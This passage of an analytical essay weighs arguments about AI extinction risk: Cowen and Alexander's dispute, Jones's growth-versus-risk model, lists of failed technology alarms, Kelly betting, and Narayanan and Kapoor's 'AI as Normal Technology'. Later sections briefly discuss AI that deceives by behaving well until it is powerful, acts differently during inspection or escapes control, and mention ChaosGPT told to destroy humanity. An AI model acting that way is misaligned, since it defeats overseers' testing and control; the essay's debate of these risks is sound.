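Cowen replied that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 6 Agents of Change* reproduces the reply, in which Cowen lists what Alexander left out: AI is coming anyway, China matters, historical reasoning is legitimate, people cannot make AI safer until they have seen more of it, and writers in Alexander's circle lean towards pessimism. He also invokes Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little any planner can know, and "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can put a probability on the outcomes.

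Cowen has a point that Alexander misrepresented him. The words "therefore, it'll be fine" are Alexander's. Cowen concluded that Americans should take the plunge because they could not avoid the uncertainty, and Alexander hardly discusses that part of the essay.

Knightian uncertainty helps Cowen less than he suggests. If nobody can put a probability on what AI will do, nobody can call extinction "pretty unlikely" either. A well-known rule for such situations, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of going ahead is extinction and the worst outcome of holding back is slower growth, maximin favours holding back. Cowen can answer this only by showing that holding back carries a comparable danger, so his conclusion depends much more on his claims about China and the end of stability than on his comparison with printing.

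Alexander answered that whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander compared this to climate change, where China's refusal to stop burning coal would be a serious obstacle but would not make warming harmless or efforts to limit it pointless. Mowshowitz replied similarly to the plane example, writing that if everyone will eventually have to board some plane, people should work on air safety first.

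Mowshowitz is wrong, though, to try to use agnosticism against Cowen. He argues that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would be worthless by human standards, so someone who is truly agnostic should expect a bad result. This is the same kind of argument as the list of alien motives. Companies train AI systems on human writing and try to sell them to people, so they are not picking at random from all possible minds.

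### Risk as a parameter

In 2023 Cowen also complained that, after some twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a model of existential risk from AI that others could examine and test against data. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* quotes his remarks.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published a model of AI's economic benefits and extinction risk that autumn in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He is probably the unnamed Stanford economist in Cowen's November column. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of its use carries a probability δ that it kills everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the standard of living it has reached, and Jones asks when it should do so.

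If c is consumption per person and u(c) is the value of a year of life at that level, another year of AI brings a gain of g·u′(c)·c and an expected loss of δ·u(c). Society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more.

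Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. If utility is logarithmic, the value of life rises from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%, so society would accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for that growth. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of life, and society should not use AI at all.

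The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under a standard alternative assumption that it falls faster, and with the risk back at 1% a year, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

Jones takes δ as given rather than inferring it from electricity, printing or anything else. Someone who trusts the record of past inventions could use it to choose a low value, but nothing in the model would confirm that choice. The model only partly meets Cowen's demand, because there are no data against which to test the risk itself. It does show why "distant possibility" is too vague to guide a decision. With logarithmic utility, it is optimal to run AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, but not to run it at all if the risk is 2%.

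Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, also treats extinction as an economic problem in a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026). He argues that technological progress raises productivity but also gives humanity more ways to do itself irreparable harm. If he is right, the risk from the next invention can rise even after a long run of beneficial ones.

### Cowen's later statements

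Cowen does not appear to have changed his mind about extinction. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an interview with the magazine The Point in which he said he had "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. In March 2026, The Free Press published his article "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" with a summary warning that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government does.

Cowen still uses electricity as an example, but now to discuss how quickly people adopt technology. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, he said that Americans took 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He expects them to absorb powerful AI faster, though not in a year or two, because people and institutions are slow to change. He did not apply this point to extinction.

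The talk was mostly about work, status and meaning, and Cowen said that strong AI would probably be good on balance. But he also said, about upheaval in politics and the professions, that "if you're agnostic, you ought to be worried", since life is good now and can always get worse. In 2023 he had treated agnosticism as a reason not to be impressed by the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see why it should justify worry about upheaval but not about extinction.

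Cowen has also kept up an argument from the 2023 column, that people who expect doom should bet on it. Financial markets showed no sign of alarm then, and the pessimists he asked had almost never changed their investments. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that Cowen was still challenging pessimists in September 2026 to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias answers that people worried about AI safety mostly advised him to buy shares, such as those of the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the advice paid off.

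That advice is consistent with their fears. An investor who expects a 90% chance of a boom and a 10% chance of extinction should buy shares, because every portfolio is worthless if everyone dies. Cowen answered in the column that there would probably be a period before the end when a pessimist could profit from falling prices. A bet on doom therefore makes sense only for someone who expects investors to see the disaster coming, and many of the people he is challenging expect little warning.

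## Lists of failed alarms and the reply about ruinous bets

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Miron counts predictions instead of technologies. He begins with present-day warnings, such as one from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, who estimates a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. Miron then lists six earlier predictions and concludes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies consistently overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation. He says AI could be different, but he would bet against it.

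Only two of the six predictions were about harm.

| Prediction | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's committee, 1946: atomic bombs will destroy civilization | Harm | No nuclear war so far |
| Automation scare, 1960s: machines will cause mass unemployment | Harm | Employment grew |
| Ken Olsen, 1977: nobody needs a computer at home | Importance | Home computers became common |
| Clifford Stoll, 1995: online life and shopping are overhyped | Importance | Both became common |
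| Paul Krugman, 1998: the internet will matter no more than the fax machine | Importance | Krugman admits he was wrong |
| Steve Ballmer, 2007: the iPhone will not win a significant share | Importance | It did |

Olsen, Stoll, Krugman and Ballmer each thought a new technology would matter less than its supporters hoped. If their mistakes suggest anything about AI, they suggest that well-informed people underestimate new technologies. This is no comfort to someone worried about AI, because a technology more powerful than expected can do more harm as well as more good.

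### The two alarms

In November 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a group of nine led by Albert Einstein, launched a campaign to raise a million dollars and publicise six statements about atomic energy. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reproduces them. The fifth was that if war broke out, atomic bombs would be used and would surely destroy civilization. Miron quotes the end of that statement but not its condition. The great powers never fought the war the committee presumably had in mind, so nobody knows whether its prediction was right.

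Miron could answer that nobody used atomic bombs in the Korean or Vietnam wars. That is a fair point if the committee meant any war involving a nuclear power. But other statements on the committee's list proved correct. It said other countries would work out how to make the bombs, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It also said the bombs would become more destructive, and hydrogen bombs followed within a decade.

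The automation scare is a better example for Miron. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) reports that President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers, particularly where new technology had caused lasting unemployment. In August 1964, when unemployment had fallen to about 5%, President Johnson still thought the problem was serious enough to sign a law creating a national commission on automation.

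The best-known warning came in March 1964, in the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum whose signatories included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the activist Tom Hayden. The memorandum warned that the country faced "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless it adopted policies like the ones proposed. This warning was also conditional, but Congress never enacted the main proposal, a guaranteed income, and mass unemployment still did not follow. Unemployment was below 4% by February 1966, when the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress delivered its report. The episode shows that a mistaken fear of technology can spread beyond cranks to presidents and eminent economists.

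Miron's two cases support very little. Suppose both were false alarms, drawn at random from all past warnings about technology. With a Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next warning comes true would then be about 17%. If only the automation scare counts, it would be 25%. These figures come mostly from the prior, but neither is lower than Hinton's estimate, which is a problem for Miron because he offers the two cases as a reason to doubt that estimate.

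### The four dismissals

The Olsen quotation may not be genuine. Olsen ran Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, and supposedly told a convention in Boston in 1977 that no individual had any reason to have a computer at home. The librarian and quotation scholar Fred Shapiro found no record of the remark from around that date. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced its popularity to a 1984 book of mistaken predictions, whose authors got it from David Ahl in 1982. Ahl had once tried to persuade Digital to sell a personal computer, and by his account Olsen's opposition doomed the plan. In a later message with the same title, O'Toole (2017) credited other researchers with finding more citations, including one from July 1982 and some in *Creative Computing*, a magazine Ahl had founded.

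If Olsen did say it, he may have meant a central household computer rather than a personal computer. According to Snopes, he was talking about a machine that would run the whole house, controlling the lights and planning the meals, and he thought nobody would want one. He told an interviewer in 2000 that he had kept computers at home almost from the start and that his wife played Scrabble on them, but he was speaking more than twenty years after the remark and had his reputation to protect. O'Toole also found a passage in *Business Week* from about 1983, which he had not yet checked on paper, in which Olsen predicted that the personal computer would fail in business. So Olsen probably did underestimate the personal computer at some point, but he was not warning of a catastrophe on either reading of the 1977 remark.

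Miron adds that more than a billion personal computers were in homes by 2000. That date is too early. InternetNews' *Twenty-Five Years, One Billion PCs* reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the billionth PC ever made shipped in April 2002, and CIO Insight's *PCs* (2008) reports that the number in use passed a billion only in 2008. Many of those were in offices rather than homes.

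In a 1995 *Newsweek* article, kept in Elon University's collection, the astronomer Stoll mocked forecasts of telecommuting, virtual communities and more democratic government, calling them all "Baloney". He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that online commerce lacked a safe way to pay and, more importantly, salespeople. He was badly wrong about shopping, but his doubt that networks would make government more democratic has held up better.

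Krugman's forecast appeared in the magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998, according to Econlib (2014). He expected the growth of the internet to slow because most people have nothing to say to each other. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the other half of the prediction, about the economy. According to Snopes, the article argued that economists' predictions fail because they overestimate the impact of future technologies, and Krugman then made the fax-machine forecast. Having noticed that pattern, he expected less of the next technology and made one of the mistakes on Miron's list.

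Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, was predicting how well a competitor's product would sell, which has no bearing on whether a technology is dangerous. He told *USA Today* that the iPhone might get 2% or 3% of the market and that he would rather have Microsoft's software on most of the 1.3 billion phones sold. MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) reported the remark at the time, and Miron mistakenly attributes it to *Fortune*. The iPhone does have about half the market in the United States, though nearer a fifth worldwide.

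### How people choose the examples

The mix-up over *Fortune* may have arisen because the quotation appears in Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008), alongside claims that the phone was a passing novelty and that it might become Apple's next failure. The 1984 book that made Olsen's remark famous was subtitled *The Definitive Compendium of Authoritative Misinformation*. Editors of such collections include only predictions that failed, so every example a writer takes from them will be a failed prediction, whatever the real failure rate is.

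In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. For evidence he points to Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears of new things. This larger collection has the same problem, because it can show that people often panic but was not built to sample warnings fairly, so it cannot show how often they were right.

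Andreessen's claim that AI will not kill everyone does not depend on the archive of past moral panics. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He bases the claim on his view that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is weak because a machine does not have to be alive to pursue a goal, as a chess program does when it plays to win, or to act in ways its owners did not intend.

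Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, endorses Andreessen's point about panics in the letter described earlier. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) adds a previous alarm about AI itself. When deep learning took off about ten years earlier, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the new fears felt similar to Ng. But they had warned about systems much more capable than any that existed in 2023, so their alarm had not yet failed. Ng also acknowledged that the latest warnings had support from prominent scientists, some of whom he respected highly, and said he would talk to worried people and keep an open mind.

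A fair sample would include the alarms that proved right:

- **Asbestos.** British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, decades before governments did much about it.
- **Leaded petrol.** In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that it would poison the public. Drivers burned it for most of the century.
- **Antibiotics.** Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria.

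A list of failed alarms would also need a rule for warnings that people acted on, because a tally of disasters would count them as false alarms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened. Similarly, programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and people still argue about how much would have broken without the repairs.

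In a more careful check for the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four clearly were. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the matter. The agency favours precaution, and Hansen and Tickner started from the critics' examples, so their result doesn't show how often warnings in general are false, though it suggests that people are too quick to call an alarm false.

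Defenders of the lists can reply that asbestos and leaded petrol never came close to ending humanity, and that every prediction of the end of the world has failed. Both statements are true, though observer selection weakens the second. Most of those predictions also came from preachers and cranks, who had no expertise in any relevant technology. A better comparison would use warnings from people who had helped develop the technology they warned about, as Hinton did. Einstein's committee, several of whose members had worked on the bomb, is the only example on Miron's list that comes close.

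The complaint about thin samples also applies to arguments from other kinds of famous quotation. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, discussed a supposedly ancient remark about badly behaved youth that people quote as proof that elders always complain. The commenter noted that the quotation is fake, and added that if everybody keeps using the same example, there may not be many others.

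### The cost of too much caution

Even someone who rejects the lists may think that past fears of technology did real damage. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, recalls that activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world by fighting nuclear power. He argues that they tied it up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which made countries rely more on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change.

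Aaronson even allows for a further twist, in which the warming prevents an ice age and the activists save civilization after all. He concludes that he cannot endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades, whether utopian or apocalyptic. This argument does not rest on a count of failed alarms. He also worries that if experts call every rude chatbot reply a dangerous failure, the public will soon ignore them, and the problems may get much more serious later.

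Two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He gave a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". His argument relies mostly on the view that education tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities and might do the same for AI, and it does not mention the history of nuclear power.

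Commenters on Alexander's newsletter disputed the history, arguing that nuclear power stalled mainly because it was too expensive for the electricity markets of the time, and that the protests were only the final setback. One of them pointed out that nuclear power is considered safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and built it slowly. If so, its good safety record does not prove that the caution was unnecessary.

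### Alexander's reply about betting everything

Alexander answers Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten). He agrees that excessive caution about nuclear power and housing did great harm, and that a world where people invent things and sometimes fail is far better than one where they never try. He calls technology a great bet. But a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and Alexander thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

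The title refers to a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose a gambler makes ten even-money bets in a row, each with a 90% chance of winning, and stakes everything each time. Each win doubles the gambler's money, and the first loss wipes it out. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so ten bets multiply it by 1.8^10, or about 357. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In that case the gambler ends up with 1,024 times the original sum, and otherwise with nothing.

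Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction f that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth:

0.9 log(1 + f) + 0.1 log(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.9/(1 + f) = 0.1/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8, so the gambler should stake 80% of their money each time.

| After ten bets | Staking 100% | Staking 80% |
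|---|---|---|
| Average result | 357 times the start | 141 times the start |
| Median result | Nothing | About 40 times the start |
| Chance of losing everything | 65% | 0% |
| Chance of ending below the start | 65% | 7% |

Most past inventions were partial bets by this standard. When a reactor melted down or a drug proved harmful, the rest of the world survived and could learn from it. A long record of winning such bets is a good reason to keep inventing things, but it does not justify a bet that could lose everything. Alexander can therefore accept every item on Miron's list and still oppose rushing to build AI.

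### Objections to the betting argument

Several readers of the newsletter pointed out that Kelly's rule is right only for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time, because that gives the highest average winnings. Another reader defended the rule on grounds that don't depend on how the gambler values money. Over a long enough run, a gambler who follows Kelly will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. But that defence requires many rounds, so it does not cover extinction, which can happen only once.

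Taken literally, the rule is also far too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule forbids any chance of losing everything, even one in a trillion. One reader asked whether humanity should then have refused to develop radio in case it revealed Earth's location to hostile aliens. Charles Jones's model avoids this problem by treating extinction as a large but finite loss.

A weaker version of Alexander's point, that small chances of ruin add up when people keep taking them, does not require logarithms. If humanity accepted Aaronson's 2% risk of extinction for each of 34 inventions, its chance of surviving all of them would be about 50%. A clean record along the way would not prove that the policy was safe, since a gambler who stakes everything on each bet also has a perfect record until the first loss.

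Some readers thought Kelly's rule supports AI research. One wrote that nobody presses a single button called AI. A chess program was one bet, ChatGPT another and an image generator a third, and Kelly's advice is to raise the stakes while the bets keep winning and lower them when they don't. This describes AI development so far well, provided that the early bets reveal the danger of the later ones. If AI becomes dangerous only once it is capable enough to escape control, a series of safe, weaker systems might give little warning, and developers could stake everything without realising it.

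Another reader replied that giving up AI completely is the real all-or-nothing bet, because it requires certainty that the critics are right. AI might also prevent other disasters. If the chance of a killer AI were one in a million and the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war were 10%, it would be foolish to base any decision on the first. These are reasonable objections to a permanent ban but weaker objections to a delay, because a society that waits ten years can still build AI afterwards, whereas extinction is irreversible. Delay would still do harm, including the deaths of people whom AI might have helped to cure. One reader also noted that a gambler can walk out of a casino, but a country that stops developing AI cannot be sure that others will stop too.

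The most damaging objection was that opponents of nuclear power might have put the odds of disaster as high as Alexander does for AI. They too could have called their case the exception and said that nobody should stake everything on it. Kelly's rule does not show which technologies put everything at stake. Alexander thinks other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, which is defensible for a power station because physicists can estimate the largest possible accident. Whether AI is different depends on arguments about AI, and Alexander and Aaronson disagree about those, putting the odds of disaster at 33% and 2% respectively.

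### Whether "technology" is one class

In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published by Project Syndicate in 2024, the business scholar Amar Bhidé argued that AI is less like nuclear weapons than like steam engines, computers and vaccines. He reasoned that such technologies develop gradually, through the undirected efforts of many people. Because his argument is about how technologies develop, he does not need to count failed alarms or explain how he chose them.

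Bhidé's comparison of AI with slowly evolving technologies has limits, because a technology can develop slowly for a long time and then have a large effect very quickly. Messenger RNA vaccines, one of his own examples, followed this pattern. Scientists worked on them for decades, but in 2020 companies went from the genetic sequence of a new virus to an approved vaccine in under a year, and billions of people soon received doses. AI has also advanced far faster since Bhidé wrote than his comparison would lead a reader to expect.

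Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to judging technology as a single category. Her July 2023 essay *The Technology Bucket Error* borrows the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon. Salamon's example is a girl who thinks being a writer and spelling correctly are the same thing, so when she misspells a word, she believes she can no longer be a writer. Elmore thinks people make a similar mistake when they group fire, ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses together as technology and then decide whether technology is good or bad.

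She adds that enthusiasts usually leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back. AI is a technology, but she thinks "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe it about as well, and each label suggests a different forecast. She would still use narrower reference classes for narrower questions, such as earlier machine-learning models for predicting what new ones can do.

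One reader defended the broad class, arguing that more cases make for a better estimate and that nobody can yet know which narrow class advanced AI belongs to. A larger sample does give a more precise average, but the average is useful only if AI is a fairly typical member of the class. Including every hair clip, for example, would produce a very precise average that mostly reflected the danger of hair clips.

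Another reader mostly agreed with Elmore but argued that many people, perhaps most, are biased against new technology while happily using what was new ten years ago. This reader compared "technological progress is good" to "lying is bad", as rules of thumb that are usually right but that strong evidence can override. They thought AI would probably turn out well, but considered the existential risk far too high and supported careful regulation. Someone else suggested that a person could expect a 90% chance of a wonderful future and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

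A bias against new technology would explain why Pessimists Archive has so much material, and it is a good reason to discount fears that spread mainly among people who know little about AI. It is a poorer explanation of the warnings Miron quotes at the start of his post. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers developing neural networks, often when few other researchers thought the idea would work, so they can hardly have been hostile to it all along.

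## Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity and the internet

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make a much fuller case than Amar Bhidé that technologies like AI develop gradually. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet in its second sentence.

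Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even technologies that transformed society, such as electricity. They think AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They offer their view as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so their thesis does not by itself contradict an estimate like Geoffrey Hinton's.

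### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Each step has its own speed limits. They think benefits and harms both come mostly from use, so a surge in invention need not cause a surge in either.

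Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, kept the old layout, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the production line. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

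Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier research, they collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

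The same limit applies to driverless cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving and more driving improves the technology, but the process took over two decades because nobody could let an unsafe car practise freely on public roads.

### The industries they cite on safety

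When Narayanan and Kapoor turn from the economy to danger, they mostly stop talking about electricity and use other examples.

| Danger | What they expect to limit it | Cases they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Market pressure on the firms that use AI, with regulation to fill the gaps | Driverless cars, automated share trading |
| Races between companies to cut corners | Rules that make firms bear the cost of poor safety | Garment-making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining, aviation |
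| Races between countries | Harm from accidents falls mostly on the country that allows them | Nuclear power |
| Misuse | Defences that work whatever tools the attacker has | Email filters and other protection against phishing |
| Misalignment | Organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones | No past industry |

Several of these industries had terrible safety records. A fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people in 1911, and exploding boilers killed well over a thousand people on American steamboats before Congress tightened the law in 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor include these industries because companies in them competed by neglecting safety until regulators penalized them for it.

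Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a mechanism, not a base rate. They don't set a threshold of harm, count trials or derive a rate. Evidence that the mechanism will not work for AI would seriously weaken their case, and they provide some of that evidence themselves. Social media companies also raced one another, and regulators were slow to act because social harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than deaths are to a faulty car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a large omission in a discussion of arms races.

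Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers cannot provide the main defence against misuse. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows a model whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Defenders therefore have to rely on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, much as they did against fraudsters without AI. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop bioterrorists by screening purchases of dangerous materials than by restricting AI models.

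Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, is the danger most relevant to extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no historical case to compare it with. They discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They reply that such a system would have to perform well in less important jobs before anyone gave it real power. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would shut it down. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard this as an important engineering problem, and think researchers have advantages in solving it, such as being able to examine a model's internal workings. The history of electricity offers no guidance on this problem, because power stations cannot deliberately behave differently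 during an inspection.

### The 2024 objection to reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected arguments from frequency before they wrote the essay. In July 2024 they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar cases, as car insurers do, or by deduction from a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. In their view, a forecaster with neither is offering a personal judgement. They considered three reference classes that people had proposed for AI: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They wrote that none of these provides any information about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

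Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that a good track record makes a forecaster's judgement about rare events trustworthy. In their example, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that each would have to make around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 forecasts each would be enough, though no forecaster makes that many either.

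"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, nine months after Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The strongest argument that the two essays are consistent is that the first objected to numerical estimates. It accepted that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights, which is how the second uses them. The second also repeats, in its discussion of policy, that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. Historians can learn from electrification how long factories take to change, since many technologies have spread through economies and can be compared. They can't learn from it how often inventions cause human extinction, since no technology has ever escaped human control.

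This defence works well for the economic half of the essay but less well for the half about danger. Near the end, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they expect established patterns to hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This default works much like a low starting probability. They also cautiously recommend that governments keep powerful AI widely available, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The advice makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely. The two essays are consistent, but the second depends on a judgement of likelihood that, according to the first, nobody can justify with numbers.

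In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic and safety arguments more clearly than in their earlier writing. They say the two hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. The economic argument is that better AI will not remove the obstacles to its adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

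The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as a normal technology would, but thought its dangers were abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse had never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. That case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. Citing them to show that AI is safe because electricity spread slowly combines their argument about adoption with their argument about misuse, which they keep separate.

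In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks, instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas rivals can match the best AI models within months. But they concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so the correction they expect is far from automatic. They warn that governments that don't invest may end up taking harsher and less effective measures.

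### The dispute over adoption

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied to the original essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had already published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years. They think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

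Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, not just on whether it is available. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

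These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. The number of users supports the AI Futures Project's view, while the amount of serious use supports Narayanan and Kapoor's. Serious use is the more useful measure for predicting economic growth. It is less useful for judging extinction risk, because a single incautious user could matter more than ten thousand cautious ones. The AI Futures Project is concerned with use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, with little regulation to slow them down.

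Alexander and his colleagues expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who barely discuss it because, according to the guide, they think the limits on an AI system's power lie mostly outside it, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experience. They argue that a system therefore cannot overcome these limits by improving its own design. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens.

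The blogger oliviahelens made a different objection in a 2026 essay that also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The blogger argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology they adopt. AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still change human life far more. This is a sound objection to treating "gradual" and "normal" as the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that gradual change gives people time to respond, whatever its size.

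### Systems that act, and failures that nobody survives

According to oliviahelens, electricity is the wrong comparison because every earlier general-purpose technology gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI can itself act on the world. An AI system might choose a harmful way to fulfil a harmless request, or someone could deliberately tell it to do harm. In 2023 an anonymous developer instructed a program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a much more capable system might succeed.

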